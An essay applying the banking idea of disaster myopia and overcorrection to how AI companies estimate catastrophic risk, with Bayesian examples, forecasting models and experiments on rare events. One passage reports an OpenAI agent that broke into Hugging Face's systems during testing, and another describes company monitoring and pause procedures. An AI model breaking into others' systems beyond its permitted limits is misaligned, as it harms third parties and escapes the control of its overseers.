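# Disaster Myopia and Overcorrection in AI Risk Assessment

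## What disaster myopia is and where the idea comes from

Disaster myopia is a tendency to underestimate how likely a rare and severe event is, and to underestimate it more the longer it has been since the last one. The term comes from research on banking, where economists used it to explain why banks make their riskiest loans in the years just before a crisis. A later version of the theory adds that lenders overestimate the danger once the crisis arrives. This reaction is called overcorrection, which means a rise in estimated risk, or in precautions, beyond what the evidence from the event justifies.

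The companies that build advanced AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, have a similar problem because the worst outcomes they worry about have no track record from which to estimate their frequency. Smaller accidents do happen, separated by quiet periods when there is no incident that people notice and remember. People might grow less cautious during those periods, then too cautious after the next accident. But estimates of risk can also fall for other reasons. People may be learning, correctly, that a danger is smaller than they feared. They may have a commercial reason to play it down. Or the danger itself may have changed.

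### The hypothesis

Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring of the Wharton School introduced the idea in a 1984 article, *Credit Rationing and Financial Disorder*. The article argued that a financial system tends to grow more vulnerable to major shocks during long periods without one. In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (1986), they applied the argument to banks that lend abroad.

The idea of disaster myopia starts from an old distinction in economics between pure risk, where people know the probability of an event with complete confidence, and pure uncertainty, where they know nothing about it. Most events fall somewhere between, depending on how often they happen compared with how often their underlying causes change, and on how well people understand those causes. If a plain floods once in 25 years on average while the land and climate stay the same, several centuries of records will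 give a good base rate, which is the event's long-run frequency before anyone considers the latest news. People can calculate the odds of a fair coin without any records because they understand the mechanism. Neither method works for financial crises, because they come decades apart, the economy changes in the meantime, and nobody understands the causes well enough to calculate a probability from them.

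A shock here means a very infrequent event with very large potential effects. Exposure is how much an organisation would lose if the shock occurred, though with AI the public may lose too. Guttentag and Herring call a bank's exposure "excessive" when the policies behind it rest on an underestimate of the shock's probability. If a bank judged the probability correctly and chose to take the risk, its exposure would not be excessive, however large it was.

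Two mental shortcuts produce the underestimate. One is the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described. It means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This works fairly well for common events but goes wrong for rare ones, because ease of recall also depends on things that have little to do with probability, such as the time since the last occurrence. The result can look like recency weighting, which means giving recent events more weight than older ones when estimating a rate. But recency weighting can be sensible if the world has changed and old data are no longer relevant.

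The other shortcut is the threshold heuristic, by which people treat a probability as zero once it falls below some low level. Guttentag and Herring took this from Herbert Simon's work on how decision-makers ration their attention. Managers probably can't avoid using it, because they don't have time to prepare for every conceivable catastrophe.

Together, the two cause the bank's estimate of the probability of a shock to fall with each year that passes without one, until the bank stops considering it. The bank lets its exposure grow and its reserves shrink. Experience does not correct the mistake in time, because shocks may be so rare that a bank can ignore them and survive for decades.

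A declining estimate of the probability of a shock does not by itself show bias. Guttentag and Herring note in a footnote that when shocks are very far apart, a Bayesian (someone who revises probabilities by the formal rules as evidence comes in) will also lower the estimate year after year. Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, made much the same point in *Why banks failed the stress test* (2009), writing that after a long enough calm, the shortcut looks more and more like fully rational updating.

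### Lending abroad before 1982

The main example in the 1986 essay is the debt crisis that broke out in August 1982. During the 1970s the big international banks greatly expanded their lending to foreign governments and companies. All loans to one foreign country carry a shared risk that domestic loans do not. If the country runs short of foreign currency, or its government blocks payments, every borrower there may stop paying at once, even those whose businesses are sound. Guttentag and Herring call this a transfer shock. US law capped what a national bank could lend to a single borrower, but in practice the cap did not apply to a country as a whole.

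Guttentag and Herring report the exposures of nine major US international banks in December 1982, four months after the crisis began. On average, these banks had lent Brazil the equivalent of 48.8% of their capital and Mexico 45.2%. The two countries owed them roughly $27 billion, so default by both would have wiped out nearly all of the banks' combined capital of about $29 billion. Eight of the ten largest US banks had lent more than their entire equity to five countries in difficulty: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Yugoslavia. Three of them had lent more than twice their equity. The nine banks' exposures to Japan (73.3% of capital) and the United Kingdom (55.2%) were larger than those to Brazil or Mexico, so size alone does not show whether an exposure was a mistake.

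Four decades had passed since the last wave of defaults by whole countries, and most of the bankers who remembered it had left the profession. Those who did know the history could tell themselves that the world had changed, since there was now an International Monetary Fund, which had not existed in the 1930s. Recent losses on foreign loans were also low. From 1971 to 1980, Citibank's annual losses averaged 0.29% on foreign loans, compared with 0.70% on domestic ones.

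The closest thing to a measurement of disaster myopia comes from a 1984 study by the economist Sebastian Edwards, which Guttentag and Herring use. Edwards used the extra interest that banks charged five Latin American countries between 1976 and 1980 to estimate the probability of default that the lenders seemed to have in mind. That probability fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, rose slightly for Brazil, and rose significantly only for Venezuela. Guttentag and Herring thought that the true probability was, if anything, rising over those years. This fits the hypothesis well, but new lenders were undercutting the established ones throughout the decade, so some of the fall may reflect competition rather than confidence.

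Guttentag and Herring had formed at least part of this diagnosis before the debt crisis. In May 1980 they wrote that a credit shock in the international loan market appeared to have become more likely, and in June 1981 they argued in a published debate with a Citibank executive that a global debt crisis was looming.

### The cycle in Herring's chart

The 1986 essay deals mostly with the decline. *Countercyclical Provisions, a Partial Answer to Disaster Myopia*, which Herring presented at a Banco de España conference in 2017, includes a chart of the full cycle, including the overshoot. Herring was discussing a Spanish countercyclical rule, which requires more protection in good times so that banks can draw on it in bad ones, and thought it a partial remedy. The chart plots the probability of a disaster against time. It contains no data and its axes have no numbers, so the percentages here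 are invented to make it easier to follow.

1. A flat line marks the true probability, say 3% a year. Nobody can observe it. Herring keeps it constant for simplicity.
2. A second line marks the probability that decision-makers have in mind. It slopes downward from the last disaster, because they find another one harder and harder to imagine. It might start at 8%, pass 3% after some years and keep falling.
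3. At some point the second line reaches the threshold, perhaps 0.5%. From then on people act as if the probability were zero. Lenders hardly charge for the chance of a disaster any more, and borrowing grows.
4. The shock comes. Another disaster is now all too easy to imagine, and the estimate leaps to, say, 10%, although the true figure is still 3%. Lenders raise their prices steeply or refuse to lend, and businesses that had no part in the trouble lose their credit.
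5. If calm returns, the estimate slides again. It passes the true value on the way down and may end up below the threshold once more.

Bankers say that they make the worst loans in the best of times, and also that no loan officer ever intends to make a bad loan. Herring uses the chart to show that these can both be true if lenders in a boom sincerely believe that the danger has shrunk. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, quotes him making the same point about property lending, where a long period without trouble persuades banks that they can ease their terms without taking more risk.

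On this account, the estimate is correct only briefly, as it moves between too low and too high. An estimate that is too low leaves banks unprepared, and one that is too high leads them to cut lending so much that the crisis gets worse.

Herring drew the true probability as a flat line, so any movement in the estimate is an error or, at best, a lucky return towards the right value. In practice the true probability changes. It probably rose before 1982, and it is even less likely to stay constant for AI, where each generation of models can bring new abilities and new safeguards within months. A jump in concern after an AI accident might be an overshoot like the one Herring drew, or it might be a late but appropriate response to a danger that had been growing for some time.

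### What nobody can demonstrate

Guttentag and Herring acknowledge that their hypothesis is difficult to test. If the probability of a shock is unknown, nobody can show that a bank is too exposed to it, even after the shock has happened. Suppose two banks were ruined after each put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100. If the first bank's estimate was right, it was very unlucky. If the real chance for the second was 1 in 10, it had badly underestimated the risk. An outside observer couldn't tell which bank was which, and so couldn't show that either was overexposed because of disaster myopia.

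Guttentag and Herring diagnose disaster myopia as doctors diagnosed disease before they could identify germs, from its symptoms and the conditions in which it tends to appear. One symptom is missing information. A bank that has never worked out what it would lose in a shock has probably not thought about how likely the shock is, and in the 1970s banks routinely lent to countries without adequate figures on what those countries already owed. Another symptom is a slow reaction to bad news. Just before August 1982, banks were still making new short-term loans to countries whose residents were moving their money abroad, some of it into accounts at the same banks. Guttentag and Herring attribute this slowness to cognitive dissonance, the reluctance to accept information that makes one's earlier decisions look foolish. They add that this can happen even when the earlier decisions were reasonable.

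Judgements of this kind can be sound but remain inconclusive, and other causes can produce similar symptoms. Haldane, for example, lists misaligned incentives as a separate failure from disaster myopia. The same limits apply to any claim that an AI company has become complacent or has panicked.

### What counts as an estimate of AI risk

The interest rate a bank charges a country indicates how risky the bank considers lending to it. AI companies set no comparable price on the danger of AI, so researchers have to infer their views from several kinds of evidence.

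The most direct expression of perceived risk is a stated probability, such as a researcher's or an executive's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by a certain year. These estimates are easy to track over time, but they are often personal opinions that don't commit anyone to act.

Published risk ratings are more official. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI said it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, 2025). The words "as though" matter because a company can adopt a high rating as a precaution, before it has established that the danger exists.

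Ratings usually belong to a safety framework, a company's published rules that link the dangerous capabilities of its models to required safeguards. The framework sets thresholds that trigger action when crossed. (These are unrelated to the threshold heuristic, which lets people stop paying attention to a danger.) On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model "may have critical cyber capabilities". The company had previously required a certain kind of monitoring only when it was training or testing strong models with tools, and it now extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. Definitions can differ even within a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the legal definitions in the EU AI Act and a US statute, and it notes that the company's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A change of wording could therefore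 be mistaken for a change in the estimate.

The last kind of evidence is the money, staff and time a company gives up for safety. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. When the system raises an alarm, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the work. Release decisions are also informative, particularly where a company requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

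Conduct is harder to fake than a rating, but it is also harder to interpret, because the amount of protection an organisation buys depends on its exposure and the price of protection as well as the probability of a shock. If monitoring became twice as efficient, spending on it could halve without any change in beliefs about the risk. Companies may also agree about the danger but disagree about the remedy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails already prevented the sort of behaviour that might require such a pause.

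An accident had prompted that pause. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing it. The break-in surprised OpenAI's officials, and in August the company slowed its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). The break-in was an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits in the world. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. It would have been a near miss, for example, if an agent under test had started looking for a way into another company's network and staff had responded to the alarm and stopped it before it got in.

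Public records tend to count actual and potential harms together. The AI Incident Database holds over 1,000 cases in which AI systems "caused or nearly caused harm", in the words of *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor likewise covers both incidents and "hazards". Its monthly count passed 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024, according to *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025). At that rate every month has AI incidents, and a period is quiet only in the sense that people don't remember any of them. Hundreds of mostly minor cases a month also don't give a base rate for the rare, severe event that disaster myopia is about. Herring (1999), in *Credit Risk and Financial Instability*, found the same gap in banks' credit models, which handled frequent losses well but were poorly equipped for the rare,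 severe ones most likely to threaten the financial system.

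## How far an estimate should move, and why it may overshoot

Nobody can check an estimate against the true probability of a rare disaster, so the next best check is to compare it with what a Bayesian would have concluded from the same evidence. A Bayesian's estimate also falls during quiet periods and jumps after a disaster. A fall counts as disaster myopia, and a jump as overcorrection, only if it is larger than the Bayesian's would be.

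### The Bayesian benchmark

Suppose disasters strike at random, at an unknown but constant rate of r per year. The usual model is a Poisson process, in which a disaster is equally likely in every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The probability of seeing k disasters in t years is then proportional to r^k × e^(−rt).

The assessor doesn't know r, so they give each possible value a weight. A convenient set of weights is the gamma distribution, in which the weight on r is proportional to r^(a−1) × e^(−br). The assessor chooses a and b, and the average of the distribution is a/b. Under Bayes' rule, they multiply each weight by the probability of what they have seen:

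r^(a−1) × e^(−br) × r^k × e^(−rt) = r^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+t)r)

The result is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + t in place of b. Its average is the new estimate:

(a + events) / (b + years)

In effect, the assessor begins with an imaginary record of a disasters in b years and adds the real record to it.

With a = 1 and b = 10, the estimate starts at 1/10, or 10% a year. Each quiet year adds one to the bottom of the fraction, so the estimate is 9.1% after one quiet year and 5.3% after nine. If a disaster comes in the tenth year, the estimate becomes 2/20, which is 10% again. (Strictly, these are rates, and a rate of 10% a year means a 9.5% chance of at least one disaster in a year. The examples below ignore the difference.)

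This estimate nearly halved over nine years and then almost doubled in one, and neither movement was a mistake. Even if the true rate was 10% all along, the assessor's estimate of 5.3% was too low only because of bad luck, since nine quiet years in a row happen about 41% of the time at that rate.

How far an estimate should swing depends on how much evidence was behind it at the start. An assessor who starts at 10% a year based on ten disasters in a hundred years drops only to 9.2% after nine quiet years. One who starts at 10% based on evidence equivalent to half a disaster in five years drops to 3.6%. If a disaster comes in the tenth year, both return to 10%, because they expected one disaster in ten years. Nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes, so large swings are easier to justify for AI risk than for a well-studied danger.

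Nuclear engineers use this formula. A training example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how often reactors lose their outside power supply. It starts from a gamma distribution with a = 1.58 and b = 43.96 reactor-years, which has an average of 3.6% a year. The example data contain one loss of power in 9.2 years. That is a rate of about 11% a year on its own, but the formula gives 2.58/53.16, or 4.9%. An engineer who moved to 11% after that one event would be overcorrecting.

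The expected change in a Bayesian's estimate is also zero. After nine quiet years in the first example, the estimate is 5.3%. A tenth quiet year would lower it to 5%, and a disaster would raise it to 10%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average 5.3%, so the likely small fall offsets the unlikely large rise. Researchers can therefore test a forecaster without knowing the true probability. If they can predict from the forecaster's current estimate which way it will turn out to be wrong, the forecaster is misusing the evidence.

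The gamma model treats a disaster as one more item in a count, but people can also learn from it what kind of system they are dealing with. Suppose that a new technology is either sound, with a 0.1% chance of disaster each year, or flawed, with a 20% chance, and that an assessor thinks it 10% likely to be flawed. The overall estimate is 2.1%. After nine quiet years it falls to 0.4%, because a flawed system would probably have failed by then. If a disaster comes in the tenth year, the estimate rises to 15%, because a sound system almost never fails. The estimate falls for years and then jumps to several times its starting value, as in Herring's chart, even though this assessor has reasoned correctly throughout. A steep rise in concern after an AI accident is therefore weak evidence of overcorrection unless we also know what people learned from the accident.

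### Recency weighting

Now take an assessor with a short memory, who has no starting estimate and gives each past disaster half as much weight every two years. The true rate is still 10% a year. For the estimates to be right on average, each disaster must add a total of one to them over all the years in which it fades. With a two-year half-life, this means that it has to add about 0.35 at the start (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 2). Ignoring the faint traces of earlier disasters, the estimate t years after the last one is

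35% × 2^(−t/2)

The estimate is about 35% just after a disaster, falls to 10% after 3.6 years and reaches 1.5% after nine. Each disaster adds a total of 1 to the estimates over time, so if disasters come ten years apart, the estimates average exactly 10%. An auditor who looked only at the average would find nothing wrong. Yet the estimate is within two percentage points of the true 10% for only about fourteen months in every ten years, and is much too high or much too low the rest of the time.

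The estimate of the assessor with the short memory keeps swinging between about 1% and 35%, however much experience they gain. By contrast, after a century with ten disasters, the Bayesian who started at 10% is still at 10%, and another disaster the next year raises the estimate only to 10.8%.

A simple calculation can produce these swings without any fear or forgetting, although they look like the cycle that the availability heuristic would cause. If a company's risk report counted only the incidents of the last five years, the estimated rate would be 20% a year for five years after a single incident and zero after that.

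A short memory also makes the threshold heuristic apply much sooner. If people stop paying attention below 0.5%, the assessor with the short memory stops after about 12 quiet years, while the Bayesian who started at 10% takes 190. Guttentag and Herring write in their footnote that a Bayesian's estimate also reaches zero eventually. In the gamma model, however, it approaches zero without ever reaching it, so treating the danger as impossible goes further than the evidence allows.

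### Systems that change

All of this assumes that the rate stays the same. As Guttentag and Herring argued with their example of the flood plain, old records are a good guide only while the causes behind them are stable.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that evidence about a model's reliability holds only for the tested version and conditions of use. The version includes the model itself, its standing instructions, its filters and the way the service routes requests. Zhao points out that even an inference about a coin assumes that the coin doesn't change between tosses, and cites research that found substantial differences in ChatGPT's behaviour between versions only months apart.

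With a system like this, it makes sense to discount old evidence. Suppose the assessor keeps the starting estimate of one disaster in ten years but halves the weight of the real record every year before adding the latest year. The real record then never counts for more than two years, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2. Without disasters, the estimate never falls below 1/12, or about 8.3%. A disaster after a long quiet period raises it to 16.7%, and after one more quiet year it falls to 12.5%.

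| Assessor | After nine quiet years | Just after a disaster in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full record | 5.3% | 10% |
| Halves old evidence every two years, with no starting estimate | 1.5% | about 35% |
| Halves old evidence every year, with a starting estimate of 10% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

The last assessor has the shortest memory in the table but is the hardest to reassure. As old evidence loses its value, this assessor returns to the original uncertainty, whereas the one with no starting estimate has nothing to return to, so their estimate drifts towards zero. Rapid change in AI is therefore a reason to take less comfort from a quiet period. Anyone who dismisses old accidents because the models are new should dismiss old quiet years for the same reason.

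The starting estimate may itself need to change, because a new version can be safer or more dangerous than the last. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns of the same problem in engineering, where the more data engineers have on an old system, the more slowly their estimate will approach the failure rate of the new one. Suppose a system has run for a hundred years without a disaster, which lowers the original estimate from 10% to 0.9%. Its replacement has a true rate of 10% and fails once in its first ten years. An assessor who pools the two records gets 2/120, or 1.7%, which is still far too low. The paper recommends estimating the effect of the change itself, which only expert judgement can supply. That may be the right approach, but it lets a company's hopes for its new model influence the estimate.

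The same difficulty comes up when a company repairs whatever caused an accident. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes work by Littlewood and Wright, who showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, failure included, and assume that the repair changed nothing. This is more conservative than discarding the record and starting the tests again, cautious as that may seem. In the gamma example, if the disaster comes in the first year, keeping the record gives an estimate of 2/11, or 18%, and starting afresh gives 10%. If the disaster comes in the tenth year, both give 10%.

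### What a clean record allows

Much of the evidence about AI comes from tests, and safety tests often end without a single failure. If a system has a probability p of failing each of n independent trials, its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so at the usual 95% level of confidence, n trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The rule also applies to time, so nine years without a disaster, without other evidence, are compatible with an average rate of one disaster every three years.

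The rule is familiar in medicine, where a trial may be too small to reveal a rare side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975 and that regulators now expect drug companies to use it. The article also notes that the rule can make a side effect nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. Because 3/n is an upper limit, a company that treated it as the expected rate for every failure it had not yet seen would overestimate most of those rates.

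A clean record also depends on how hard people looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. An AI company with no recorded incidents might have safe models or poor monitoring.

The number of failures depends as much on how often a model is used as on its failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the basic formula, in which expected failures equal the number of queries multiplied by the probability of failure on each. If a model fails once in ten million uses and people use it a million times a day, it will fail about every ten days. If use grows tenfold, it will fail about once a day, even though its failure rate hasn't changed.

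Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a typical evaluation contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day. Failures that never appeared in testing can therefore appear through scale alone. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise found that a model that seems safe can still produce rare harmful outputs once enough people use it. Older software had the same problem. Zhao retells a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. A single customer could ignore such a fault, but 5,000 customers would together see it about once a year.

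When use of a system is growing, an organisation that counts only quiet years can relax just as the risk rises. Suppose the Bayesian assessor starts with ten million imaginary uses instead of ten imaginary years, and people use the system a million times a year. After nine quiet years, the estimate is one disaster in 19 million uses, or 5.3% for the coming year, as before. If use then jumps to ten million a year, the expected number of disasters in that year is 0.53. The estimated risk per use has fallen since the start, but the next year is much more dangerous than any before it.

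These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, but neither is guaranteed. Zhao warns that 2,000 responses can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials, since many of them may share the same users or the same state of the service. Attacks fit the assumptions even less well, because attackers choose their inputs to get around the defences. Some researchers get more information from tests without failures by scoring how close each input came to causing one. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), forecasts based on these scores tend to be too low if real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lacked.

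### Diagnostic expectations

The assessor with the short memory overreacts by giving the last disaster too much weight. *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2017) offers a different explanation, in which people overreact to the change in the evidence. It starts from Kahneman and Tversky's representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging something to be common in a group because it is distinctive of that group. Most Irish people have brown or fair hair, and about 10% have red hair, compared with 1% of people worldwide. Because red hair is so much more common in Ireland than elsewhere, it comes to mind at once when people think of the Irish, and they overestimate how many have it.

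In the model, news works in the same way. People compare what is likely now with what was likely before the news, and the outcomes whose probability has risen most come to mind most easily. The distorted probability of an outcome is proportional to

(probability now) × (probability now / probability before)^θ

where θ (theta) is the strength of the distortion. At θ = 0, people are fully rational.

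Suppose some news should raise the probability of a disaster from 2% to 5%, and θ is 1. The probability of disaster grew by a factor of 2.5, so it gets a weight of 5% × 2.5 = 12.5%. The probability of no disaster shrank from 98% to 95%, so it gets a weight of 95% × 95/98, or about 92%. These weights add up to slightly more than 100%, and scaling them down to total 100% gives a perceived probability of about 12%. People therefore raise their estimate by about ten percentage points when the news justifies a rise of three.

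The same habit can produce neglect as well as panic, because good news makes people underestimate the risk. If the rational probability falls from 5% to 2%, the perceived probability drops to about 0.8%.

Bordalo and colleagues estimate the strength of overreaction at 0.91, which would mean that forecasters revise their expectations nearly twice as far as the news warrants. They calculated this from professional forecasts of the extra interest that riskier US companies pay to borrow. They describe the calculation as rough because they had only about 60 quarters of data and had to assume a particular model of the economy.

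The model also shows how slight overoptimism can make people greatly underestimate the probability of a disaster. Suppose economic conditions follow a bell curve and a disaster is anything more than two standard deviations below the average, which has a probability of about 2.3%. If optimism raises people's estimate of the average by one standard deviation, the disaster threshold seems to be three standard deviations below it, and the perceived probability drops to 0.14%. When conditions are stable, one standard deviation is a small amount, so even mild overconfidence about ordinary results can make the worst ones seem almost impossible. Similarly, steady improvement in an AI system's everyday behaviour could lead people to underestimate the probability of its rarest failures.

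*Neglected Risks* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) presents an earlier, simpler version of the model, which uses representativeness to explain why investors can underreact to bad news for months and then panic. After a run of good news, investors picture a continuing boom and play down everything that does not fit. A few bad reports among the good ones look like accidents, so investors react too little. But once the latest news contains a larger share of bad reports than they expected, they see a bust as the typical outcome, dismiss the good reports as luck and react too much. In the most extreme version of the model, they go straight from treating default as impossible to treating it as certain. Gennaioli and colleagues suggest that this is why markets stayed calm when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in 2008 but panicked when Lehman Brothers collapsed later that year.

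In this model, people neglect a danger when it looks unlike the recent news, even if it is not improbable, but the threshold heuristic leads them to neglect only dangers they already think extremely unlikely. If AI risk assessment worked as the model describes, a steady run of minor incidents would cause little concern as long as it was no worse than expected, and a modest cluster of worse incidents could then cause great concern.

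### Over-extrapolation

Diagnostic expectations explain a sudden jump in fear, but fear can also last too long. *Expectations and Credit Slumps* (Falato and Xiao, 2022) models this with over-extrapolation, in which people project recent trends too far into the future. Falato and Xiao built the model to fit survey answers from US banks.

In the model, the probability of an economic disaster changes from year to year and tends to drift back to normal. Only its current value is needed to forecast it, but the banks in the model also take last year's value into account. The probability they perceive is a weighted geometric mean of the two values, which with equal weights is the square root of their product.

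Suppose the true probability rises from 2% to 4% to 8%, then falls back to 4% and 2%. On the way up, the banks in this model perceive 2.8% when it is 4%, and 5.7% when it is 8%. On the way down, they perceive 5.7% when it is 4%, and 2.8% when it is 2%. They are too optimistic as the danger grows and too pessimistic as it fades. The name "over-extrapolation" is a little confusing, because the banks' estimates lag behind the true probability. People who extended the latest trend would expect a falling danger to keep falling, and would be too optimistic in a recovery.

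Their fear in the example is an overcorrection because it outlasts the danger, even though it never exceeds the true peak of 8%. If caution after an AI accident followed this pattern, the extra precautions would build up too slowly and stay in place after the danger had passed.

Lasting fear can also be rational. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) proves that people who learn from experience and choose the best available strategy can still end up overestimating the chance of bad, unlikely outcomes. People who underestimate a danger keep taking the risk until experience corrects them, but those who overestimate it stay away and so never learn that they were wrong. Someone who gives up a kind of investment after a bad year may be wrong about it forever, yet giving it up may still have been the best decision at the time, because finding out more would have cost too much.

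### How the explanations differ

The explanations' predictions differ most for a period when nobody learns anything new. If the availability heuristic is at work, the estimate keeps falling because the last disaster is further away. With diagnostic expectations, the distortion disappears. When the latest news leaves the probability unchanged, the fraction in the formula equals 1 and people hold the rational estimate. Bordalo and colleagues show that, on average, the errors are corrected as soon as the surprise is over.

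A quiet year is slightly good news, so the formula also distorts the estimate slightly in quiet periods. For the Bayesian assessor who started at 10%, the rational estimate falls from 5.6% to 5.3% in the ninth quiet year. With a strength of 1, the diagnostic estimate is only a little lower, at 5.0%. If a disaster comes in the tenth year, the rational estimate rises to 10% and the diagnostic estimate to 18%. The model therefore produces a large overcorrection but almost no disaster myopia.

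Diagnostic distortion alone therefore cannot explain why people neglect a danger for decades. The neglect would last that long only if good news kept arriving, such as rising profits in a credit boom, or if people compared the present with a more distant past and not only with the last period. Bordalo and colleagues mention the second possibility. It would make both the optimism and the fear last longer, and the predictions would be harder to distinguish from those of the other models.

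After a disaster, the three kinds of fear differ mainly in timing. Diagnostic fear should drop back quickly once the news stops, even if nobody has fixed anything. Over-extrapolated fear should fade more slowly than the danger. Fear that comes from availability should also fade gradually, but it should keep falling until it is below the correct estimate.

To test these predictions for AI, researchers would ideally compare two companies that each had a year without incidents, one with no new information about its models and the other with encouraging test results. Confidence should grow at both companies if availability is the cause, but hardly change at the first if diagnostic expectations are the cause. AI companies release new models and test results every few months, so researchers would struggle to find one that went a year without new information.

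## Experiments on how people judge rare events

An experimenter who sets the odds of a gamble knows the true probability of the rare event, so the experiment can show directly whether people neglect the event and whether they overreact when it happens.

### Learning the odds by experience

When people are told the odds, they tend to give rare events too much weight. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, about four in five participants preferred a sure loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. This looks like the opposite of disaster myopia, but in daily life people are rarely told the odds and have to rely on what they have seen.

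Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested whether people choose differently when they learn about a gamble from experience rather than from a description. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles for small sums of real money. Half the students read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed them one random outcome from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which button to play for money.

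In the pair most like a disaster, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is a slightly larger loss on average. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. A greater taste for risk can't explain this, because the students who clicked avoided gambles with a rare prize. When the choice was between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points and a 25% chance of winning 3, 64% of those who read the odds went for the bigger prize, but only 12% of those who clicked did. Across the six pairs, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Rare events counted for less among students who clicked in every pair, though one of the six differences was not statistically significant.

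Hertwig and colleagues found two causes. First, the students stopped clicking early, typically after about 15 clicks, or seven per button. In small samples, people are more likely to see a rare event too seldom than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss, about 285 of them will see the expected two losses, 323 will see more and 392 will see fewer. In the experiment, 78% of the students who clicked saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied. Second, the students gave more weight to later results, which is called recency weighting. The second half of each student's clicks predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

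Erev (2024), in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, calculates the largest sample that will probably not include a given rare event. If the event has a 5% chance of occurring in each observation, that sample is 13 observations. For a disaster with a 1% chance each year, the same calculation gives 68 years, so most people will retire without having seen one.

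Critics argued that sampling error explained the whole finding, since someone who has never seen a loss may be reasoning as well as the evidence allows. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, removed the sampling error and found that people still gave rare events too little weight.

Erev describes an experiment with a similar result. Participants read the exact odds of two options, a certain loss of 1 or a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and chose between them 25 times. They chose the gamble 49% of the time before they saw any results, and 65% of the time after five rounds with results. Both options had the same average loss, so neither choice was a mistake, but participants gambled more often even though they had learned nothing new about the odds. If the same thing happens in AI companies, writing a probability into a risk report won't keep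 staff cautious through a long run of uneventful releases.

### What people say and what they do

Hertwig and colleagues inferred from people's choices how much weight they gave rare events, without asking them to estimate probabilities. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, collected both choices and probability estimates. In their first experiment, 24 Technion students chose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. The average loss was the same for both options. After each choice, the students saw the results of both options, and from round 51 they also estimated the chance that the large loss would come up next.

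The students' average estimate of the chance of a loss was 27%, but the loss had come up about 16% of the time. If the chance were 27%, the gamble would lose them an average of 5.4 points a round, so they should have avoided it, but they chose it in 80% of those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 students overestimated the danger while acting as if they underestimated it.

In another experiment, 20 students could take a gamble with a 15% chance of a large prize. They overestimated this chance too, at 21%, but took the gamble only 23% of the time in the rounds where they gave estimates. A liking for gambling would have made them take it more often.

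Right after a loss, the students took the gamble less often, even though they said that another loss was less likely. This belief is the gambler's fallacy, the idea that an event is not due because it has just happened. The same pattern appeared in an experiment with 40 students and in a survey about suicide bombings in Israel.

| Study | Measure | After no bad event | After a bad event |
|---|---|---|---|
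| 24 students, rounds 51–100 | Estimated chance of a loss | 28% | 18% |
| | Took the gamble | 81% | 74% |
| 40 students, rounds 201–400 | Estimated chance of the worse outcome | 23% | 19% |
| | Took the gamble | 82% | 77% |
| 85 students, bombing survey | Chance of another attack (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.52 | 2.21 |
| | Own caution (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.58 | 3.56 |

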